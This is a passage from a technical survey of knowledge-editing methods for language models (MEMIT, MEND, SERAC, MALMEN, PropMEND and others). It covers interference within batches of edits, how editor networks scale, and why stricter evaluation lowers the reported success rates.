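Dkᵢ = sum over j of βᵢⱼrⱼ, where βᵢⱼ = kⱼᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹kᵢ

Here rⱼ is the residual of fact j. Ideally, βᵢᵢ would be 1 and the other coefficients zero, so each fact would receive only its own change. When keys overlap, each fact receives a mixture of changes meant for others.

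The extreme case is a batch with several facts about one subject. MEMIT computes the key from the subject's name, so these facts have the same key, but each needs a different value. One matrix cannot return two outputs for the same input, and least squares settles on an average. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with 100 facts about a person called John Smith and the same 100 facts spread over different subjects. The success rate with one subject fell sharply at a batch size of just 2 and was below 50% at 10. These are the rates at 100:

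| Model | Different subjects | One subject | One subject, shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |

The last column shows Dong and colleagues' remedy, which searches for a single value vector that gives all the right answers for the subject. One vector can carry several facts because the rest of the prompt determines which one applies. Updating someone's job, employer and home town together is an ordinary request, though editing a hundred facts about one man is not. CounterFact's filtered batches exclude only contradictory edits to the same subject and relation.

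Edits about different subjects can also interfere with each other. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested MEMIT on Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 edits. MEMIT succeeded on 86% of a varied set of zsRE facts, but on only 71% of French statements about capital cities and 64% of Chinese ones. These gaps don't prove interference, because capitals may be harder to change than the zsRE facts. A mixed batch of 50 French and 50 Chinese statements is stronger evidence, since MEMIT succeeded on only 56% of them, less than for either language alone.

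Meng and colleagues had found no such penalty. When they mixed two relations in one batch of up to 700 facts, the score was close to the average of the scores for the two relations edited separately, and they concluded that variety neither helped nor hurt. But they used GPT-J, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* describes as easier to edit than other models. Mixing languages may also cause problems. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that when MEMIT wrote facts in English, interference between them was especially strong in languages very different from English.

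Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, proposed a general account of these failures. An earlier version of their paper put them down to "embedding collisions", in which the keys and residuals of different facts overlap. The later version refines this. Similar keys do little harm if the facts also need similar changes, because a mixture of similar changes is still roughly right. The trouble comes when the pattern of similarity among the keys doesn't match the pattern among the residuals. For each fact, the researchers compared its similarity to every other fact on both counts and summarized the mismatch as a misalignment score. They then wrote batches of CounterFact facts with MEMIT:

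| Facts in the batch | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-7B total misalignment | Deepseek-7B accuracy | Deepseek-7B total misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.5% | 79 | 99.5% | 68 |
| 500 | 90.0% | 243 | 98.6% | 223 |
| 1,000 | 86.8% | 554 | 97.8% | 562 |

The totals exaggerate the trend because they add up one score per fact, so they would grow with the batch even if misalignment per fact stayed the same. Misalignment per fact rose by about 40% in LLaMA2-7B and 65% in Deepseek-7B. Yet Deepseek-7B lost less than two points of accuracy, while LLaMA2-7B lost almost twelve, so something besides misalignment must determine how much accuracy a model loses.

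Comparing facts within a batch gives the account better support. Dai, Ji and colleagues put five unrelated tokens in front of each of 200 edited prompts. LLaMA2-7B still gave the new answer 94% of the time for the ten facts with the lowest misalignment, but only 46% of the time for the ten with the highest. For Deepseek-7B, the figures were 94% and 55%. Ten facts per group is a small sample, but the difference is large and appeared in both models.

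The earlier version's remedy was to add noise while searching for the targets, to push the facts apart. The later version instead makes the residuals similar wherever the keys are similar. Both kept efficacy at around 90% for 10,000 facts on six models, so these results don't favor either explanation.

### Large batches on newer models

The earlier version of the *EAMET* paper also shows how much MEMIT's scores depend on CounterFact's loose standard. Dai, Ji and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if the new object was the model's most probable answer, with ten different short passages in front of the prompt. After 10,000 edits, the results varied enormously:

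| Model | MEMIT efficacy | MEMIT generalization | ROME efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 25.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 48.0% | 34.8% | 4.1% |
| Deepseek-7B | 62.1% | 42.0% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 89.2% | 60.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 93.8% | 62.0% | 51.0% |

MEND scored below 1% on both models it was run on, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaEdit, a later variant of MEMIT for repeated edits, did worse than MEMIT on all six models. The differences between models don't follow size or age in any simple way, and some may come from tuning, since the settings the researchers list cover only two layers per model, with λ from 500 to 50,000. With 15,000 facts, MEMIT's efficacy was still 87.6% on LLaMA3-8B but had dropped to 77.5% on Qwen2.5-7B.

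Large batches can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts, which CounterFact's scores do not cover. In one test in *Moir*, MEMIT wrote 5,000 facts into an instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. Efficacy was 59.9% and generalization 24.6%, and the edited model solved only 0.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

Competing approaches also have trouble with large batches. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) compares MEMIT with editors that put the new facts in the prompt without changing the weights. The prompt-based editors did better with small batches, especially on questions about what follows from an edit, but MEMIT kept more of its performance as the batches grew.

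Dividing the facts into smaller batches can reduce interference. Yoon and colleagues wrote 4,096 facts into one layer of Llama-3-8B, all together or in successive batches. The single large batch had the worst efficacy and generalization, although it preserved neighbouring facts better. Four batches of 1,024 gave the best overall result, but they had tuned λ for batches of that size, which probably favoured it. A batch of 4,096 adds more new keys to the formula, so the same λ gives the old keys less protection. Batches can also be too small. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that 10,000 single edits in a row reduced AlphaEdit's efficacy, generalization and specificity to zero on a LLaMA model, and that larger batches quickly improved them.

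## The Stanford editors: MEND and SERAC

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues published at Stanford a few months before ROME, uses a second neural network to produce each edit, whereas ROME and MEMIT calculate edits from a formula. The group trained this editor network on tens of thousands of sample corrections, until its weight changes fixed the given answer, carried over to rephrasings and left unrelated answers unchanged. Once the network is trained, a new correction takes one step.

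### What MEND took from earlier methods

In Editable Neural Networks, the 2020 method that started this line of work, Sinitsin and colleagues trained the model itself to be easy to correct. Their loss had three parts:

loss = L_task(θ) + c₁ × L_edit(θ′) + c₂ × L_loc(θ, θ′)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a trial correction by gradient descent. L_task preserves the model's performance on its original task, L_edit falls when the correction works, and L_loc rises when the correction changes other answers. The method adds no parameters, but it alters the model before any edit is requested. Training has to hold a copy of the original model in memory to keep the altered model close to it, which is one reason the method didn't fit on the Stanford group's hardware.

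KnowledgeEditor, from De Cao and colleagues, leaves the model alone until an edit arrives. A separate recurrent network reads the question, the old answer and the new one. For each weight matrix W, it produces a mask m, an offset b and a scale α, which reshape the fine-tuning gradient ∇W:

W′ = W − α(m ⊙ ∇W) + b

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask and the offset each have rank one, because a full matrix of either would be too large to generate.

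MEND uses a separate editor, as KnowledgeEditor does, and a loss that scores the edited model on both success and preservation, as both earlier methods do. Its main novelty is that the editor reads the gradient instead of the text. Mitchell and colleagues thought KnowledgeEditor's task was unnecessarily hard because it had to translate words into weight changes without seeing the gradient, which already indicates which weights affect the answer.

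### Turning one gradient into another

A 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix has 100 million entries, and so does its gradient. Even a single linear layer that took this gradient as input and produced a rank-one edit would need 2 trillion weights.

MEND avoids this because the gradient for one token is the product of two vectors. Let u be the vector entering W and z = Wu the output. Let δ be the gradient of the error with respect to z. The weight in row i and column j affects the error only through zᵢ, where it multiplies uⱼ, so its gradient is δᵢuⱼ. For the whole matrix:

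∇W = δuᵀ

The editor therefore needs to read only u and δ, which together have 20,000 numbers. It returns two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃, and their product is the edit:

W′ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

MEND learns the step size α separately for each layer. When the text has several tokens, MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors and adds the products, so the edit can have a rank of 10 or even 100, whereas ROME's edits always have rank one.

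The editor itself is small. Leaving out some scales and offsets, it computes

h = x + σ(A₁x), then output = h + σ(A₂h)

where x is u and δ joined end to end, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and A₁ and A₂ are low-rank matrices. Before training, the group set one factor of each matrix to zero. The σ terms then vanish, and the editor returns its input unchanged. Training therefore starts from an ordinary fine-tuning step and improves on it, whereas an editor with random weights would first have to learn that the gradient is useful at all.

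On distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, replacing this starting point with a random one cut edit success from 0.86 to 0.27. The inputs are rescaled because the entries of u and δ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. Without rescaling, success fell to 0.02. On BART-base, a question-answering model, leaving out either feature lowered success by only a few points.

### The training loss

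Each training step uses a sample correction, a rephrasing of it and an unrelated question. MEND applies the edit and then measures

loss = 0.1 × L_edit + L_loc

L_edit = −log P(new answer | rephrased question), after the edit

L_loc = KL divergence between the answers to the unrelated question before and after the edit

Training passes the error back through the edited weights to update the editor, while the language model's original weights stay fixed. Because L_edit uses the rephrasing, the editor learns to generalize beyond one prompt.

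MEND doesn't require knowing where the model stores a fact. Mitchell and colleagues edited the MLP matrices in the last three layers of GPT-style models, far above the middle layers that causal tracing later picked out. Their success is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can work at many depths. The type of layer mattered more than depth. In GPT-J, editing attention matrices had a success rate of 0.54, compared with 0.88 for MLP matrices.

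### Results up to 11 billion parameters

Edit success here is the average accuracy on the edit prompt and its variants:

| Model | Task | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | Text continuation | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Text continuation | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | Question answering | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | Question answering | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

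MEND was the only method that worked well on all four models, and it did little damage to their other behavior. It raised GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning.

The GPT results concern text continuation, not facts. Each edit made the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens that the group had sampled from distilGPT-2, such as "Deputy Attorney General. Later, he was replaced". The test of generalization used the same passage with up to half of it cut from the beginning. High scores therefore show that MEND can make GPT-J produce a chosen string after a shortened passage, but not that it can change what the model answers about a subject.

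The T5 models did answer factual questions, but some edits to smaller versions affected answers that should not have changed. After an edit naming Opel as the maker of the Astra, a 770-million-parameter T5 still gave the right makers for the Mustang and the Model S, but it assigned the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. After an edit naming Michael Jackson as the artist behind *Thriller*, a model also credited him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*. Mitchell and colleagues attributed such errors to drawing the unrelated training questions at random, which meant the editor rarely had to distinguish one car from another.

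Batches were harder than single edits. MEND computes a separate weight change for each correction and adds them all together. These are the success rates on BART-base, with each editor trained for the batch size on which the group tested it:

| Edits in the batch | Editable Neural Networks | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

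### The forecast for models of 100 billion parameters

The prediction that variants of MEND would probably scale to hundreds of billions of parameters is based on a test of a lighter editor. In a model the size of GPT-3, u and δ together contain nearly 100,000 numbers, but the shorter of the two has only about 10,000. Mitchell and colleagues therefore tried a version that transforms only the shorter vector. Its edit success on distilGPT-2 was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the full version. On BART-base, the two versions had almost the same edit success.

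Those models have 82 million and 139 million parameters, so the forecast extrapolates to models more than a thousand times larger. The experiment shows that the editor can be made smaller with a moderate loss of success, though on distilGPT-2 the lighter version also raised perplexity by 0.593 instead of 0.225. It is little evidence of whether the edits would work in a far larger model, because results on small models are a poor guide: KnowledgeEditor's success on BART-base had not carried over to T5-XXL. MEND's results on models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters support the forecast better, because they show no decline.

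Training the editor also takes memory beyond the editor itself, because it involves running the language model and passing errors back through the edited layers. At full precision, T5-XXL's weights filled the group's largest graphics card, so the group had to halve the precision. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes for its weights alone, about 16 times as much as T5-XXL.

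### Why MEND deteriorates

An editor network learns to transform the gradients of one particular set of weights. Each edit changes those weights, so the next gradient comes from a model the editor wasn't trained on. Mazzia and colleagues conclude that MEND gradually loses its ability to edit as the model moves further from its original weights. They cite an experiment by Zeyu Huang and colleagues in which KnowledgeEditor, which has the same weakness, failed after at most a couple of successive edits. Training a new editor after every few edits would solve the problem, but editing is meant to avoid repeated training.

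MEND is also limited by the choice of training examples. For question answering, the group trained it on zsRE's plausible targets, which are easier to edit into a model than CounterFact's improbable ones. That may help explain why it generalized poorly in Meng and colleagues' CounterFact tests. Retraining it on CounterFact fixed this, but the edited model then also gave the new answers for neighbouring subjects. Training with random unrelated questions would not have taught the editor to avoid this.

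### SERAC: leaving the weights alone

The Stanford group's next method gave up changing weights. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, argued that gradients are a poor guide to which other questions an edit should affect. Different parts of a network may handle different inputs, so the gradient for one question can miss the weights behind a related one. Their system, SERAC, has three parts besides the original model:

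- a memory that stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson";
- a scope classifier, which estimates the probability that a new question falls under a stored edit;
- a counterfactual model, a small language model that answers such questions using the edit.

The classifier compares each new question with every stored edit and picks the closest match. If it gives that match a probability of at least 0.5, the counterfactual model reads the edit and the question, then answers. Otherwise the original model answers without the edit.

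In the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues had already tested a simple lookup close to this. It stored the average hidden state of each edited question and returned the new answer whenever a later question's state was near enough. The lookup worked on more than 99% of zsRE edits but on almost none of the longer Wikipedia passages, and it was very sensitive to the distance threshold. SERAC replaces the fixed threshold with a trained classifier and uses a model that can reason from the stored answer instead of just returning it.

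The classifier was distilBERT, a compact version of BERT. For question answering, the counterfactual model was T5-small, and the model whose answers it replaced was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. The group trained the classifier to identify questions covered by an edit and, separately, trained the counterfactual model to answer them.

They also built harder tests. One asked questions that follow from an edit, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", and checked for damage on questions chosen for their similarity to the edited one. Another gave a fact-checking model new evidence about a claim. In a third, the edit was an instruction to feel positive or negative about a topic, with no question or answer attached. The table gives edit success, with the share of other answers that changed in brackets, for ten edits at a time:

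| Test | Fine-tuning | Lookup | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.94 (0.05) | 0.82 (0.19) | 0.99 (0.01) |
| Harder questions | 0.32 (0.11) | 0.52 (0.13) | 0.48 (0.26) | 0.91 (0.03) |
| Fact-checking | 0.60 (0.00) | 0.57 (0.01) | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.05) |

On the test of opinions, SERAC scored 0.99, while MEND scored 0.49, which is no better than chance. The group tried one edit about bananas, and it turned a chatbot that loved them into one that found them too sweet. The researchers noted that a government could use the same technique to make a chatbot repeat propaganda.

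SERAC also handled 75 simultaneous edits to T5-large almost as well as one, whereas MEND damaged more answers than it corrected. SERAC stores each edit as an entry in its memory, so the order of the edits makes no difference. Most of SERAC's mistakes came from the classifier. On the harder questions, the classifier recognized 98.5% of simple rephrasings but only 85.5% of the questions that required an inference, while the counterfactual model answered both kinds almost perfectly. In fact-checking, SERAC applied an edit to 29% of the closely related claims that the edit should not have affected. The classifier compresses each sentence into a single vector, which makes it hard to distinguish two sentences that differ only in whether they give a death toll of 105,000 or 111,000.

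Results from outside Stanford agree. Mazzia and colleagues reprint scores from a 2023 comparison in which Yunzhi Yao and colleagues edited GPT-J. SERAC succeeded on 90% of zsRE edits and nearly all CounterFact edits, and changed at most about 1% of other answers. MEND succeeded on 46% of zsRE edits and 74% of CounterFact edits, and on CounterFact it changed 96% of the answers that should have stayed the same.

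The same SERAC editor worked nearly identically with T5 models of different sizes, but this isn't evidence that the method can edit large models, because the large model takes no part in answering a covered question. In the question-answering test, covered questions took 31 milliseconds and uncovered ones 92, because T5-small answers the covered ones and is faster than T5-large. With a far more capable base model, a user who asked about an edited fact would still get the small model's answer, which could be worse. The old fact also remains in the base model's weights, so SERAC can't be used to test a theory about where a model stores it.

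Mitchell and colleagues also tried keeping the classifier but using the original T5-large to answer, with the edit in its prompt. Success on ordinary questions fell from 0.99 to 0.49, so T5-large often failed to use the edit. Newer models follow their prompts far better, which makes this simpler method a serious alternative to editing.

### MALMEN: replacing the sum with least squares

Other groups went back to changing weights and tried to fix MEND's difficulty with batches of edits. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, traced the problem to the way MEND adds separate weight changes together. The editor designs each change for one key, but once they are added, all the changes act on every key and can cancel each other out.

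For example, suppose a matrix has one row. One edit should raise its output by 1 for the key (1, 0), and another should lower it by 1 for the key (1, 1). The changes (1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5) each work exactly on their own, but their sum, (0.5, −0.5), raises the first output by only 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The single change (1, −2) would achieve both edits.

MALMEN looks for that joint solution. For each key uⱼ, it works out the change in output that the editor intended, dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ, where Sⱼ is the separate weight change. With the keys as the columns of U and the intended changes as the columns of D, it then finds the one matrix S that minimizes

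‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²

and the solution is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, in place of the covariance of ordinary keys. MALMEN thus combines the two approaches, using a trained editor to determine what to write and least squares to determine how. It relies on the editor's training, rather than an explicit mechanism, to protect old keys.

With 512 edits to the smallest GPT-2, combining the changes by least squares instead of adding them raised efficacy from 52.2% to 99.7%. On GPT-J, MALMEN wrote 8,192 zsRE facts with 99.7% efficacy and 92.8% generalization. It took 12.25 hours to write 16,384 facts, including the editor's training, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours. Like other zsRE tests, these would not have detected most damage to neighbouring facts.

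Tan and colleagues also tested MEND more fairly, by retraining it for batches of edits. Meng and colleagues had tested it on up to 10,000 facts with an editor trained for single edits, which was bound to do badly. The retrained MEND still handled less than a hundredth as many facts on GPT-J as MALMEN did at similar performance. MALMEN's editor still depends on the starting weights, so it suits one large update better than a long series of updates.

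### PropMEND: training for consequences

MEND's training loss rewarded the editor only for making the model answer rephrasings of the new fact correctly. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) instead rewarded correct answers to questions that follow from the new fact. For example, if the edit makes Keir Starmer prime minister, the edited model should give Starmer's year of birth when asked when the prime minister was born. *PropMEND* also fed the editor the gradient for the whole sentence and let it change lower layers than MEND had.

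On RippleEdit, a dataset of such consequences, they separated questions whose answer appears in the edited sentence from those whose answer does not. The second group is the real test, because the model can't answer by copying from the edited sentence. Llama-3.2-1B answered 9.2% of these questions correctly before any edit, 8.2% after MEND, 12.7% after MEMIT and 22.4% after PropMEND. Putting the new fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%.

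Many of those questions concerned people the model knew little about, so the group wrote a second test around well-known things. It introduces an invented person, Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, and asks for the currency of his native country. The model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B:

| Questions about | Before editing | MEND | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 12.3% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
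| New entities | 6.8% | 9.9% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| New entities and relations | 9.1% | 10.9% | 17.7% | 51.9% |

"Familiar" means they occurred in the editor's training data. PropMEND matched the prompt only on familiar material and lost most of its advantage when both were new. Using over seven times as many training examples and an editor of 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edited, raised accuracy to 98.5% on familiar material, but accuracy stayed at 17.8% when both were new. The editor seems to have learned specific links between facts and their consequences rather than a general way to make a fact usable. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits, on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

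### Editor networks in 2026

The newest editors address MEND's dependence on the starting weights by training on whole sequences of edits, so they also learn to edit models that earlier edits have already changed. RLEdit, from 2025, treats a sequence as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the current weights and the next fact, the action is the weight change, and the reward is high when the edit works, recent edits still work and other answers stay the same.

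*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a second network that selects which layers to change for each fact. Its reward is the improvement over changing all the candidate layers. HiEdit changed only half of those layers per edit and beat RLEdit by 8.48% on average, in tests that included 20,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B. The gain doesn't establish HiEdit's premise that different facts sit in different layers, because changing fewer layers may reduce the accumulated damage whichever ones are changed.

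Other groups have reused parts of the older designs. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) aims at large batches of edits. It trains its editor to predict the required change in a layer's output, to avoid noise that its developers attribute to MALMEN's way of combining gradients. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts MEND's editor to models that also process images, including Gemma-3 and InternVL-3.5.

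The only systematic study of how such networks scale concerns a related task. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026) trained networks of 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters to generate an adapter, a small set of extra weights that teaches a frozen model a large body of facts. Performance improved smoothly as either network grew, and enlarging the language model helped much more than enlarging the network that generated the adapter. This supports MEND's old forecast only indirectly, because their network takes facts as input instead of gradients and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they explicitly distinguish the task from knowledge editing.

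*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of facts that survive editing, covers ROME and MEMIT but leaves out editor networks because of the resources needed to train them. Once trained, though, editor networks are fast. Liu and colleagues found that 50 edits to Qwen-2.5-1.5B added 102 seconds to the running time with PropMEND and 1,059 seconds with MEMIT.

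## Whether an edited fact behaves like a known fact

A person who learns that a landmark is in Paris can state that fact in any wording, deny that the landmark is elsewhere and work out which country it is in. Most scores in the earlier sections come from tests that require much less of an edited model. From 2023, several groups tested the same editors more strictly, and nearly all found that the usual scores are too high.

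### How the usual scores flatter an edit

CounterFact's main scores check only whether the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, scored the same edits by this rule and by exact match. They used MEMIT to write 2,000 invented facts from the Wiki-Counterfact dataset into Qwen2.5-7B. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 90.1% of cases, but the model's output matched the new answer in only 58.0%. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, the two figures were 99.6% and 98.2%, so the looser rule overstates success more on some datasets than on others.

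Tests that do look at the model's output usually rely on teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer before the model predicts the next one. Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" but the model would begin its own answer with "Harvard". The first word is marked wrong, but the tester then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model continues with "Institute of Technology", as it would after almost any question. It scores three words out of four, even though its own answer would have been wrong.

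The same group measured this effect in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) and found that the teacher-forcing score barely separates facts Llama-3-8B knows from facts it doesn't. They put 2,000 zsRE questions to the unedited model and had another model judge whether its answers agreed with the reference answers. About a third did. Under teacher forcing, 40.6% of the answer tokens counted as correct on those questions, and 37.6% on the other two thirds.

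The usual protocol also tests efficacy with the exact prompt used for the edit and cuts off the output at the length of the expected answer, which can hide errors. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that gave Llama-3-8B the answer "April 1st" to the question "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?" The usual test repeats the question word for word, supplies "April", and stops after the model produces "1st", so the edit gets full marks. When the model writes freely, it produces "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which contradicts itself.

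### The same edits under stricter scoring

Yang and colleagues built a dataset of 19,249 ordinary questions called QAEdit. The questions come from three established question-answering sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each model they used only the questions it had answered wrongly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715, and they made every edit to a fresh copy. They then changed the scoring in four ways:

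- a short instruction precedes the question;
- the model writes the whole answer itself;
- the output continues until a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a line break;
- GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges whether the answer is right.

They compared six editors. Besides ROME (with its keys corrected), MEMIT and MEND, these included a version of fine-tuning that trains one layer on the answer alone. The other two, GRACE and WISE, store edits in extra modules beside the original weights. The table gives efficacy on QAEdit under the usual scoring and then under the stricter scoring:

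| Editor | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% → 61.1% | 100.0% → 56.2% | 100.0% → 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% → 58.5% | 84.5% → 55.5% | 98.7% → 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% → 55.2% | 85.0% → 56.3% | 96.7% → 64.9% |
| MEND | 94.2% → 33.3% | 90.3% → 54.4% | not run |
| WISE | 99.8% → 21.6% | 97.9% → 2.4% | 91.0% → 12.1% |
| GRACE | 98.3% → 1.2% | 99.1% → 1.8% | 99.9% → 1.8% |

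The paper's headline result is a fall from about 96% to 38.5%, the average of the six editors on Llama-2-7B-chat. GRACE and WISE account for much of the fall; the other four editors average 52%.

The scores also fell on the old datasets, so harder questions can't explain the drop. On Llama-3-8B, ROME's efficacy fell from 99.6% to 82.0% on zsRE and from 99.9% to 87.7% on CounterFact. Across all models and editors, the average on zsRE fell from 95.6% to 43.8%.

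To find out which change mattered most, Yang and colleagues ran a controlled study with 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8B. Arranged in order, their results show how the score falls as each change is added to the previous ones:

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 41.2% |
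| Model writes its own answer | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
| Output runs to a natural stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 0.0% |

The biggest loss for ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning came from letting the output run on. The loss was even larger without the instruction, with ROME dropping from 95.4% to 47.8% and fine-tuning from 100% to 20.2%, so an instruction evidently helps the model to stop.

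Part of this last drop occurred because the judge's prompt said to mark repeated answers as incorrect. In one example, an edited model correctly answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics but gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name three times. Other outputs went on to false or irrelevant statements, and the paper doesn't report how many were of each kind. ROME's 55.6% therefore measures whether the model gives a usable answer. The 78.3% is probably a better measure of whether the edit put the right answer into the model at all.

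Under the stricter scoring, fine-tuning one layer did about as well as ROME on QAEdit, and it generalized better to paraphrases on Llama-2-7B-chat (56.0% versus 41.1%). ROME's advantage was specificity. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, ROME preserved 84.5% of the answers that should not have changed, while fine-tuning preserved 13.8%.

Some later work has adopted the stricter approach of judging edits by answers the model writes freely. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, makes this a core measure because editors that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse without it.

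### Correcting mistakes that models really make

Another weakness of the older datasets is that nobody checks whether the model was wrong before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, demonstrated this with Llama-2-7B on three of them:

| Accuracy of Llama-2-7B | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.4% | 37.5% | 61.4% |
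| After ROME | 97.4% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| After MEMIT | 97.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% |

They took the first row to mean that the model already answered many of the questions correctly. Teacher forcing more likely explains much of that row, since the 37.5% on zsRE almost equals the credit Llama-3-8B received for answers it didn't know. Either way, a score of 97% does not mean the editor corrected 97 mistakes out of 100.

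Huang and colleagues built their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, from questions that models answered wrongly. They collected 143,557 fact triples from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped those with more than one right answer. They turned the rest into questions and kept the ones that a model got wrong, which came to more than 12,000 for each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then tested seven editing methods on about 2,000 of these questions per model, so efficacy was zero before editing.

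Fine-tuning on the answer, which had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of the mistakes in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues report a similar drop for MEMIT. ROME generally did somewhat better than MEMIT, but both did worse than GRACE and worse than putting the new fact in the prompt.

GRACE came first on efficacy in HalluEditBench but last in Yang and colleagues' tests. HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the plain question, while Yang and colleagues put an instruction before it. This probably matters because GRACE looks up stored edits by matching hidden states. In Yang and colleagues' controlled study, adding the instruction alone lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%. Other HalluEditBench results support this explanation. When the questions were rephrased, reversed, or put as multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, GRACE made the model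 less accurate than before editing, while ROME, MEMIT and the fine-tuning methods brought slight gains at best.

HalluEditBench also measures damage that CounterFact misses, because its specificity questions cover other facts about the edited subject. For example, changing the model's answer about OpenAI's chief scientist should not change its answer about OpenAI's chief executive. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, ROME and MEMIT left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged. Fine-tuning on the answer did best, leaving around 80% unchanged on Mistral-7B.

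This reverses the ranking on CounterFact, where ROME changed facts about other subjects far less than fine-tuning did. Both results fit ROME's formula, which replaces the layer's whole output for the edited subject.

Edits held up better against contradiction. Huang and colleagues told the edited models up to ten times in a row that their answer was wrong. ROME and MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B survived almost unchanged, but in Llama-2-7B every method's edits failed quickly.

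### Whether the consequences follow

An edit that changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki should also change the chief scientist's country of birth from Russia to Poland. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built the RippleEdits benchmark to test them, covering single edits and consequences at most two steps away, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to change the related facts consistently.

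Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested the consequences of edits with questions that take several steps, or hops, to answer. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one part of their dataset has 1,000 cases each of two, three and four hops. The other has 1,868 single-edit cases, 1,421 of which need only two hops. Every case has three wordings of the same question.

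The second part uses real facts that changed over time. When Zhong and colleagues wrote these into GPT-J, the edited model recalled the individual facts almost perfectly with every method except fine-tuning. But the edited models did much worse on the multi-hop questions than the unedited model had. Their accuracy fell further as the group applied edits from more cases at once, up to all 1,868.

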